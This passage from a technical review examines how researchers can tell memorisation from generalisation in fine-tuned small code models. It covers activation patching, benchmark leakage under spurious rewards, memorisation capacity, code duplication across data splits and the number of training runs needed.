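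Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by leaning towards cakes all the time, whatever it is reading. They tested this by removing the average difference from the fine-tuned model. At every token, they replaced the part of the hidden state that lies along the difference with the corresponding part from the earlier model:

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{before}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{after}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

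For example, suppose the average difference points along the first coordinate. If a token's hidden state is (3, 1) before fine-tuning and (5, 4) after, the result is (3, 4).

If the shift is overfitting, removing it should raise the loss on the fine-tuning texts and lower it on ordinary web text. The loss on the fine-tuning texts rose in all three models tested. The loss on web text fell in the Qwen and Llama models but rose slightly in Gemma 3 1B. Exchanging unrelated directions had a similar effect in Gemma, and Minder and colleagues think its hidden states had moved so far that any exchange did damage. The evidence for overfitting is therefore good in the Qwen and Llama models and unclear in Gemma.

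The researchers then mixed ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one web text for every ten training texts weakened the traces considerably. With twice as much web text as training text, adding the average difference had almost no effect on what the models wrote about. Llama 3.2 1B lost its traces with the smallest amount of web text, but it also learned the false facts less well. The other two models kept more of the facts. Trace strength is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has learned, since the trace can nearly disappear while the model keeps most of what it learned.

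The traces may also appear only after training on narrow data. Minder and colleagues found weaker traces after training on a wider domain, and little or none after broad training on conversations. Fee functions are narrow data, so the average difference for a model fine-tuned only on them would probably make it write about parcels and prices.

Such a trace would not prove that the model had learned to write fee functions. Adding the same vector to every input can make prices more likely everywhere, but can't by itself determine which price goes with which function, or how to combine a charge with a rate. A model that memorised the functions and one that learned the formula would probably both show the trace. So might a control model trained on exchanged function bodies, because its data would be about the same subject.

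### Shared circuits

Patching can test more directly whether recall and calculation use different parts of a model. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. Du and colleagues looked for the circuits that produced memorised wrong answers and correct new answers, in their addition model and in a second model that had to combine two facts.

The second model learned, for example, that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen. It then had to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", and some of the training questions had wrong answers. The model must first work out that the mentor is Drew if the question is new, but it could in principle go straight from a training question to a memorised wrong answer.

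Patching every connection separately would take too many runs, so Du and colleagues used an approximation that needs two runs and one gradient calculation. They built each circuit from the most important connections, keeping enough to reproduce 90 to 99 percent of the effect on the answer. The circuits for new questions overlapped heavily with those for memorised wrong answers and were often a subset of them.

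That finding alone is not conclusive, because a large circuit will contain much of any smaller one by chance. If the memorisation circuit includes 80 percent of all connections, it should contain about 80 percent of a random circuit. In the addition model, the memorisation circuit included a very large share of the connections.

The result of a second experiment is harder to explain by chance. Du and colleagues trained probes to find the directions in the hidden states that identify the person in the middle, such as Drew, and removed those directions, using the removal of a random direction as a baseline. Removing the probe directions damaged the answers to new questions most, but it also made the memorised wrong answers substantially less likely. The model was evidently using the person in the middle to retrieve memorised answers too, although it did not need to.

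To see what memorisation had changed in the addition model, they compared the final checkpoint with an earlier one that still gave correct answers to the sums with wrong training labels. One of these sums was 3536 + 4028, which was labelled 6108 instead of 7564. The neuron that mattered most to the wrong answer had an activation of 2.07 in the earlier checkpoint and 0.18 in the final one. For most other sums, its activity followed much the same pattern in both checkpoints. Memorisation had changed the neuron's response to this sum, while the neuron continued to help with others.

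Du and colleagues then ran the final model while replacing its neuron activations, one layer at a time, with those from the earlier checkpoint. Replacing them in the higher layers sharply weakened the memorised answers, while accuracy on new sums stayed at 100 percent.

These results rule out a clean division of such a model into memorising and generalising parts. Removing memorising neurons separated the two fairly well in Doshi and colleagues' network, but here the same neuron served both purposes. Patching could still separate the two behaviours because it undid a change made late in training instead of deleting a component. This required a checkpoint that had learned the rule but not yet memorised the exceptions, and a fine-tuned code model may never pass through such a stage.

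### Higher scores from meaningless rewards

Reinforcement learning with spurious rewards is a more realistic case than addition or questions about Adam's mentor, which have little to do with the benchmarks on which developers report progress. The training program rewards answers at random, or rewards wrong ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B nevertheless improved on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, while a version of Llama 3.1 8B gained little or got worse.

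Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, checked whether Qwen had seen the problems before. They gave each model the first 60 percent of a problem and let it continue. These are the percentages of problems for which it reproduced the rest word for word, or gave the right answer without having seen the rest:

| Model | MATH-500, rest reproduced | MATH-500, right answer | LiveMathBench, rest reproduced | LiveMathBench, right answer |
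|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 53.6 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

LiveMathBench was released after the Qwen model, so leakage is a good explanation for the difference. Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and trained Qwen on them. Correct rewards produced steady gains beyond the ceiling estimated for the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

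Prompt format also contributed to the gains on MATH-500. The original Qwen model scored much lower with the chat template than without it, and most of the apparent gain from training only brought the model up to its original score without the template.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for where in the model the recall happens. They treated a question as leaked if Qwen2.5-Math-7B got it wrong before training with spurious rewards and right afterwards. Then they copied activations from the trained model into the original, layer by layer, and counted how many right answers this restored. The number remained high through layer 20 and dropped abruptly at layer 21.

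Because the early layers also scored high, patching alone does not single out any of them. Yan and colleagues focused on layers 18 to 20 because the drop comes immediately afterwards, and because leaked and other questions diverged most strongly there. They tested the choice by exchanging weights in the MLP blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately. These are the results for leaked questions from MinervaMath, another benchmark:

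| MLP weights | Right answers |
|---|---|
| All from the trained model | 88% |
| Trained, with layers 18–20 from the original | 72% |
| Trained, with layers 21–22 from the original | 78% |
| Original, with layers 18–22 from the trained model | 46% |
| All from the original model | 50% |

Restoring the original weights in layers 18 to 20 removed 16 of the 38 points gained, so the changes to those layers were necessary for part of the gain. They were not sufficient, because the new weights in layers 18 to 22 gave the original model no advantage. On MATH-500, restoring layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy from 98 to 86 percent, and the original model scored 78 percent. The original model's score is surprisingly high, since the questions were supposedly selected because it got them wrong. The selection may have depended on the prompt format or on chance.

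Yan and colleagues believe these layers trigger memorised answers. This fits the evidence of leakage for MATH-500 but is less convincing for MinervaMath, because Wu and colleagues found almost no sign that Qwen could reproduce its problems. Given 60 percent of a problem, Qwen completed the text exactly in 0.37 percent of cases. Some of the gain on MinervaMath may therefore have come from something other than leaked answers.

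Selecting questions that the trained model got right is also risky, since almost any disturbance will make it get some of them wrong. Yan and colleagues' controls reduce this concern. On LiveMathBench, accuracy stayed at 70 percent whichever layers they exchanged. In another test, they weakened selected neurons in layer 19 only when a probe flagged a question as leaked. The probe flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions on which the model had improved, and none of 100 from LiveMathBench. The intervention removed 19 of the 128 right answers, which suggests that those depended on these neurons but leaves the other 109 unexplained.

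Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, provide evidence that leaked answers cannot be the whole explanation for such gains. They applied random rewards to checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and tested them on newly generated arithmetic word problems:

| Checkpoint | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
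| End of pretraining | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Soon after training on selected, task-focused data began | not stated | 26.8 points |

The model could not have memorised the answers to these problems. A coin toss gives no information about which answers are right, so the gains must come from what the model already knew and what it read in the prompts.

One experiment suggests that training prompts need not contain real problems. Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. After this training, one checkpoint's score on real problems rose from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, its score never exceeded 23 percent.

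However, the gains varied widely between runs and checkpoints. The average gain of 26.8 points came mostly from four of eight runs. Across twelve checkpoints from the same stage of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8. The best run is also misleading, because identifying it requires knowing the right answers. This instability makes the results easier to reconcile with those of Wu and colleagues, who found no reliable improvement on fresh problems with a different model.

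Mao and colleagues also found that random rewards improved results on short Python exercises at later checkpoints. They acknowledge that the cause may be superficial, such as a better way of choosing among answers the model could already produce. That would resemble the wrapper Jain and colleagues describe, in which training makes an old ability easier to use. A gain after spurious rewards therefore does not prove leakage, which needs a separate test such as having the model complete partial problems. Nor does a gain on fresh problems prove that the model learned the task during that training. Testing that requires a comparison with a model trained on uninformative rewards.

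### Limits of patching

Patching reveals only components that respond to the difference between the two runs. Comparing prompts with rates of 2 and 1 can show where the model handles the rate, but not where it recognises a fee function or what makes it add the fixed charge, because both prompts require these same steps. If fine-tuning taught the model to add the charge, this comparison would not reveal it. A researcher therefore needs several pairs of prompts, and even then the result applies only to prompts like those tested.

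A successful patch can also mislead researchers about where the model computes the answer. A state near the end of the model has already received the results of all the earlier layers, so copying it may restore the answer even if the calculation took place much earlier. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a set of components that is sufficient for a behaviour need not be the smallest such set.

When a state copied from another model fails to produce the answer, the reason is ambiguous. Yan and colleagues suggest that the drop at layer 21 occurred because training had changed the form of the representations, so the original model's remaining layers could no longer use them. If so, the copied state still contained the information.

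Code is harder to test this way because the two prompts have to align token for token, and a new variable name may take two tokens where the old one took one. The answer is also usually a whole program. In the addition model of Du and colleagues, the first digit nearly determined the rest of the answer. When given the correct first digit, the model completed the correct sum even for examples it had memorised wrongly. But a function body often starts with `return`, which determines almost nothing about the rest. It is more useful to supply the code up to a price or an operator and measure the effect on the next token.

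Patching can locate a change without showing whether it supports recall or a general rule. To find out, the researcher can replace a layer's output in the fine-tuned model with the earlier model's output, then test the model separately on seen and held-out functions. If the model loses 30 percent of its correct answers on seen functions and 5 percent on held-out ones, the change in that layer mainly supports recall. If it loses 30 percent on both, the change supports something both sets share, which could be the fee formula or only the format. Making the same replacement in a control model trained on exchanged bodies would help distinguish these two possibilities.

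## Why the checks weaken in small code models

Comparing seen with held-out functions is informative only if the model can do the task at all and the held-out functions are new to it. With small code models, one or both conditions often fail. Other problems, such as too few training runs, affect models of any size but take less compute to fix in small ones.

### Room for the training set

It is tempting to assume that a small model has to learn the rule because it has no space to memorise the examples. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much space there is. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sequences of random tokens, which contain no rule to learn. N sequences of S tokens each, drawn from a vocabulary of V tokens, contain

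$$H = N\,S\,\log_2 V$$

bits of information. The better a model predicts its training sequences, the fewer bits it takes to encode them with the model's help, and the saving is the amount the model has stored. As the researchers added sequences, the stored total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 350 million parameters could store about 1.26 billion bits. Suppose the fine-tuning data are 10,000 functions of 100 tokens each, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, so each token carries at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits. The functions then contain at most 10,000 × 100 × 15.6 = 15.6 million bits, or 1.2 percent of the model's capacity. Real functions contain much less information because most of their tokens are predictable.

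The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is an extrapolation from smaller models, and it depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter in a similar experiment. At that rate the model could still store 275 million bits, and the functions would take up less than 6 percent of that. Pretraining does not use up this capacity either. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) fine-tuned all the parameters of a small pretrained model on random sequences. It stored 3.95 bits per parameter, though it may have lost some of what it had learned before.

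Morris and colleagues also trained models from scratch on ordinary text, and these began to improve on new text only when the training set exceeded their capacity. One explanation they mention is that a model that has no room left to store examples separately has to share information between them. A 350-million-parameter model trained on 10,000 functions never reaches that point, because filling it would take about 800,000 functions even if every token were random.

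A researcher can limit a model's capacity to memorise by training only a LoRA adapter, but even a very small adapter may have enough capacity to memorise the training data. Tan and colleagues trained one with only 550,000 parameters on Qwen2.5-0.5B, and it stored about 1.4 million bits. The two three-digit prices in a fee function contain about 20 bits (2 × log₂ 1000), so the prices in 10,000 such functions contain about 200,000 bits, a seventh of what the adapter stored.

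Capacity is a ceiling, however, and a model may use very little of it. Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned a larger adapter, with 2.2 million parameters, on 2,000 three-digit additions. For each sum they calculated how many bits fine-tuning saved in encoding the answer, then subtracted the total for 2,000 held-out sums from the total for the seen ones:

$$G = \sum_{\text{seen}} (\ell_{\text{before}} - \ell_{\text{after}}) \;-\; \sum_{\text{held-out}} (\ell_{\text{before}} - \ell_{\text{after}})$$

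Here ℓ is −log₂ of the probability the model gives to the right answer. Learning to add reduces ℓ for both sets, while memorising reduces it only for the seen sums. G averaged 215 bits. It averaged 22 bits for control adapters trained only on additions outside both sets, presumably because the two sets were not equally hard. The remaining 193 bits amount to a tenth of a bit per sum, although the adapter could store millions of bits.

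The same kind of adapter readily memorised answers that could not be worked out. In a second experiment, the training data included questions such as "What is the code of user80400?", with a random two-digit answer. Each answer contains 6.6 bits, and after 12 repetitions the model had stored 5.4 of them on average. Fee functions combine a formula with arbitrary prices, so a model could learn the formula and still memorise the prices.

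Calculating G for a fine-tuned code model is a good way to address the uncertainty about capacity, because G measures what the model stored instead of what it could have stored. The addition result may not hold for harder tasks. The original model already solved 77 percent of the sums, so it had little to learn, and models that cannot find a rule tend to memorise more.

### Whether smaller models leak more

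The clearest comparison of sizes for code comes from Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*. They fine-tuned StarCoder2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters for three epochs on 20,000 Java files. They then gave each model 100 tokens from a file and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 50. These are the percentages of successful extractions, with the rise since before fine-tuning in brackets:

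| Copies of the passage in the data | 3 billion | 7 billion | 15 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 (+2.5) | 6.1 (+4.2) | 7.5 (+5.2) |
| 2 | 23.7 (+17.2) | 23.8 (+18.1) | 35.2 (+27.7) |
| 3 | 45.1 (+32.9) | 45.0 (+34.8) | 54.4 (+41.7) |
| More than 3 | 63.1 (+36.8) | 57.8 (+32.9) | 60.9 (+30.9) |

Salerno and colleagues' conclusion that smaller models are more prone to leak fine-tuning data holds only in the last row, and only from the second epoch on. For passages with one, two or three copies, the largest model leaked most and also gained most. Even in the last row, the smallest and largest models end up only 2.2 points apart, which is about one standard error for two samples of 1,000 passages.

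The results show that a 3-billion-parameter model can reproduce a good deal of its fine-tuning data, especially when the data contain copies, but much of what it reproduced was not program logic. Among passages with three copies, the smallest model completed 65 percent of the licence notices and 25 percent of the passages of ordinary code. The largest model completed 69 percent of the notices and 39 percent of the code passages.

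Researchers comparing models of different sizes should therefore report unique and repeated passages separately, and exclude licence notices. The increase in the completion rate during fine-tuning is also more informative than the final rate, because the smallest model could already complete 26 percent of the most repeated passages before fine-tuning, even though the dataset's creators had removed near-copies of StarCoder2's training files.

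### When the model cannot do the task

Suppose a small model gets none of the held-out fee functions right after fine-tuning, and a probe for the kind of function scores 62 percent both before and after. The model may have memorised its training functions, or it may have learned nothing at all. The probe cannot distinguish these cases because neither adds information that it could detect. Checking accuracy on the training functions would help, since it will be high if the model memorised them and low if training failed.

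The model may also be able to do part of the task but not give its answer in the expected form. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning*, introduced a test in which this is a real concern. The model reads a program and lists which functions call which others when the program runs. Its score, F1, combines precision (the share of listed calls that took place) with recall (the share of actual calls that it listed):

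$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B had a precision of 7.5 percent and a recall of 13.0 percent, for an F1 of 9.5. LoRA fine-tuning on 8,454 programs raised its F1 to 65.1. The 7-billion-parameter version improved from 27.1 to 68.4, and the 32-billion-parameter version from 46.6 to 71.2.

Li and colleagues attribute the small model's larger gain mainly to bookkeeping, meaning that the model learned how the benchmark records calls. For example, creating an object does not count as a call to a function with the class's name. This explanation is plausible, since a model that starts at 9.5 has many simple errors to correct, but nobody checked which errors the 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped making. The errors they examined came from Claude Opus 4.6, a far larger model that they had not fine-tuned.

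The fine-tuned models also wrote out their reasoning before answering, imitating examples by GPT-5.4, while the original models were told not to give explanations. The gain of 55.6 points may therefore combine better command of the format, the benefit of reasoning in writing, and a better understanding of which functions call which.

A control model could isolate the last of these. Within each training program, the researcher would swap the functions' call lists and adapt the written reasoning to match. The control would learn the format, the habit of reasoning first and the fact that calls usually go to functions in the same program, but not how to work out which function calls which. If it reached an F1 of 40, only about 25 points of the gain could be attributed to learning the task.

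One of two further remedies for scores near zero is to measure the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy. Suppose the right operator in a held-out function has a probability of 0.01 before fine-tuning and 0.20 afterwards, while a wrong operator remains the most probable. Accuracy is zero both times, but encoding the right operator with the model's probabilities now takes log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 fewer bits. A control model can show how much of this improvement comes from the format.

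Another way to check a flat probe result in a small model is to run the same probe on a larger model from the same family that does learn the task. If the probe's accuracy rises there, the probe can detect this kind of learning, and the flat result is stronger evidence that the small model didn't learn the task. If accuracy stays flat there too, the property being probed was probably a poor choice.

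### Copies that cross the split

Programmers copy so much code that randomly splitting a dataset often puts copies of the same file in both the training and test sets. In *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, Allamanis (2018) looked for near-copies in ten datasets whose creators had already tried to remove exact copies. The duplicated share ranged from 5 to 69 percent across the datasets. He estimated that in one collection of JavaScript files, about 24 percent of test files would have a near-copy in the training set.

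He then trained a simple language model on the JavaScript files and tested it with and without these copies. With them, it predicted 55.1 percent of all tokens correctly, and without them 49.1 percent. The difference was much larger for identifiers, the names of variables and functions, where accuracy fell from 17.7 to 8.6 percent. If 24 percent of the test files were copies, the model must have predicted about 46 percent of the identifiers in those files correctly:

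$$0.76 \times 8.6 + 0.24 \times 46 \approx 17.6$$

Removing copies also lowered the accuracy of other models. One that predicts variable names fell from 55.0 to 34.4 percent, while one that predicts the types of program elements, an easier task, fell from 75.7 to 71.8 percent. So removing copies matters most when a check depends on names or other rare tokens.

The effect grew as Allamanis gave his language model longer vectors, so a small model may be affected less by copies than a large one. But even his largest version was tiny by today's standards, and the StarCoder2 results show that models with 3 billion parameters benefit from copies too.

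His method for finding near-copies compares the names and fixed values in two files. It counts the files as copies if they share at least 80 percent of the distinct names and values across both, and at least 70 percent when repetitions are counted. This works for whole files but not for functions like `parcel_fee`. If someone copies that function and changes only its name to `letter_fee`, the two versions share three of five distinct items (`kg`, 4.35 and 1.17), or 60 percent, so the method would miss the copy. It also skips anything with fewer than 20 names.

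Replacing every name and number with a placeholder before the comparison would catch this copy. But all fee functions with the same formula would then count as copies of one another, and keeping them on one side of the split would leave no held-out examples of the task. For very short functions, a near-copy may not be clearly different from another example of the same rule. A practical compromise is to test on two sets of held-out functions, one that shares the formula and one that needs a new combination of steps, such as a fee with a discount.

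Dividing the data by project instead of by file also reduces duplication between the training and test sets, but doesn't eliminate it. In a large Java dataset, this reduced the share of test files with copies in the training set from about 24 to 9 percent. Li and colleagues divided their call benchmark this way and state that doing so rules out leakage, but that claim is too strong because programmers also copy code between projects.

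Copies of held-out examples in the pretraining data can also weaken a before/after comparison. Hernández López, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such copies in *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models*. They identified the overlap between CodeSearchNet, a common pretraining dataset, and five fine-tuning datasets. They then pretrained one version of a model with the overlapping examples and one without, and fine-tuned both. The first version did better on the test examples it had seen in pretraining.

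The advantage on test examples seen in pretraining was larger with LoRA and other methods that change few parameters. When Hernández López and colleagues froze more layers of the model that had seen some of the test examples, its performance dropped considerably more on the new examples than on the ones it had seen. UniXcoder and GraphCodeBERT showed the same pattern. This weakens the earlier evidence from UniXcoder that training only the last layer or two teaches a model to search code, because some of the "new" queries may have been in its pretraining data.

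Even a well-cleaned corpus can contain older versions of a held-out file. According to *Git History Is a Pangenome* (2026), the usual methods for removing near-copies compare files from a single point in time, and nobody had applied them across the versions in a project's history. The paper makes no claim about how such versions affect training, so they are a possible but unmeasured source of overlap.

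Allamanis recommends a simple baseline that can only memorise. For each held-out function, it finds the most similar training function and copies that function's answer. If this baseline does nearly as well as the trained model, the held-out set is too close to the training set. For probes, the equivalent baseline is a classifier that is given only the names in each function. Renaming tests show whether the model itself depends on those names.

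### Abilities that come and go

A comparison of two checkpoints assumes that nothing important appears and disappears between them. Li and Sreedhar, in *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, found several exceptions in a model with 11.5 million parameters, trained on simple stories. They followed eight structural abilities during training with five seeds. Three of them rose to a peak in the first 2,130 steps and then declined in every seed:

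| Test | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| End of sentence | 74% | 24% |
| Continuation after a modal verb | 87% | 66% |
| Adjective order | 89% | 64% |

A researcher who compared only the first and last checkpoints might conclude that the model had never learned to predict the end of a sentence well. To find where the model lost this ability, Li and Sreedhar used activation patching between the peak and final checkpoints in two more runs. The results implicated the first three blocks in both runs, though in one the effect was too weak to be statistically reliable. The most important attention component also differed between the runs. Li and Sreedhar present the result as a source of hypotheses about one small model, which seems right.

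The training loss may not show that a model has switched to memorisation. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* describes models that could answer either by using examples in the prompt or by recalling what they had stored in their parameters. They first learned to use the prompt, then switched to recall while the loss continued to fall. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) points out that a final preference for memorising is unsurprising if it gives a lower loss. It is harder to explain why a general solution that is less accurate on the training data appears first and then fades.

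These models were small and none was a code model, but memorisation in code models can also reverse direction during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, StarCoder2-7B could complete 39.5 percent of a sample of passages from its pretraining data. This fell to 1.5 percent after one epoch of fine-tuning and rose to 11.0 percent after the second. A comparison that stopped after the first epoch would have suggested that the model had forgotten almost everything it had memorised.

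The remedy is to save more checkpoints, particularly early ones. In a run of 2,000 steps, a researcher could save 13 checkpoints, with one at the start, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 1,024, and one at the end. At two bytes per parameter, these take about 9 gigabytes for a model with 350 million parameters and 390 gigabytes for one with 15 billion.

Looking at many checkpoints also makes a chance peak more likely. It is safer to find the peak in one set of runs and then measure the ability at the same step in others.

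### How many runs are enough

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes three models on real functions and three controls on exchanged bodies. Probe accuracy rises by 17, 19 and 21 points in the first group and by 10, 12 and 14 in the second. A permutation test estimates how easily chance could produce such a difference. The researcher assigns the labels "trained" and "control" to the six models in every possible way, and counts how often the difference between the group averages is at least as large as the real one. The number of ways is

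$$\binom{6}{3} = \frac{6!}{3!\,3!} = 20$$

Only the true assignment puts the three highest scores together in the trained group, so the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. No result with three runs per group can give a lower one, however far apart the groups are. With five runs per group, there are 10!/(5! 5!) = 252 ways, and the smallest p-value is 1/252:

| Runs per group | Possible assignments | Smallest one-sided p-value |
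|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.001 |

Even five runs may be too few if the researcher tests every layer. With 24 layers, a common correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.002 (0.05/24), so each group needs six runs. Choosing one layer in advance, using a separate run, avoids the need for this correction.

If each trained model is paired with a control that has the same seed, the researcher can exchange labels only within a pair, which gives 2³ = 8 assignments for three pairs and 2⁵ = 32 for five. Pairing removes some of the variation due to the seed, but a p-value below 0.05 requires at least five pairs.

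A small number of runs can still provide good evidence when the difference is large. Tan and colleagues used three seeds, so the p-value from a permutation test on their addition results could not go below 0.05. Yet the difference of 193 bits was about eight times its standard error. A t-test, which uses the size of the difference, would give a much smaller p-value, but it assumes that results across seeds roughly follow a bell curve, and three runs are too few to check that.

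The test must treat each training run as one observation. Five models form ten pairs, but the pairs share models, so they are not independent. When measuring agreement between seeds, the researcher should repeatedly reassign the models to groups and recalculate the agreement each time. Narrow networks agree less with one another even when they have all learned the task, so small models may need more runs than large ones to show the same difference.

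### What small models make affordable

Of these problems, only low accuracy and weak agreement between seeds come mainly from small size. Copies and revealing names come from the code itself and affect large code models too, perhaps more. Spare capacity, short-lived abilities and too few runs can occur in any model. A larger model would not solve the capacity problem, because it has more room to memorise the training set.

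Small models take much less compute to fine-tune. Salerno and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter StarCoder2 on two graphics processors in about 25 hours, or about 50 processor-hours. The largest model took six processors about 110 hours, or about 660 processor-hours. The compute for one run of the large model is therefore enough for about thirteen runs of the small one, which could be five trained models, five controls and three spare runs to choose a layer.

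With so many runs, a researcher can measure memorisation much as the counterfactual definition requires, by retraining without particular examples. Suppose ten models each train on half of 10,000 functions, with each function included in the data of exactly five models. Near-copies of a function are included or left out together. For each function, the researcher compares the average probability assigned to its body by the five models that trained on it with the average from the five that did not.

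The estimates for single functions need some caution, because even if the models had memorised nothing, all five models trained on a function would do better on it than the other five in about one case in 252. Among 10,000 functions, this would happen by chance for about 40. The estimates are more reliable for groups of functions, such as those with unusual prices.

Researchers can also control all of a small model's training data. Jin and Rinard trained their robot model from scratch, so they could keep certain states out of its data, and Hernández López and colleagues could pretrain the same model with and without the overlapping code. But a model trained from scratch on a small, clean corpus lacks the broad knowledge of code that a pretrained model has before fine-tuning. It may memorise examples that a pretrained model could predict easily, so researchers need to check the result on at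 least one pretrained model before applying it to such models.
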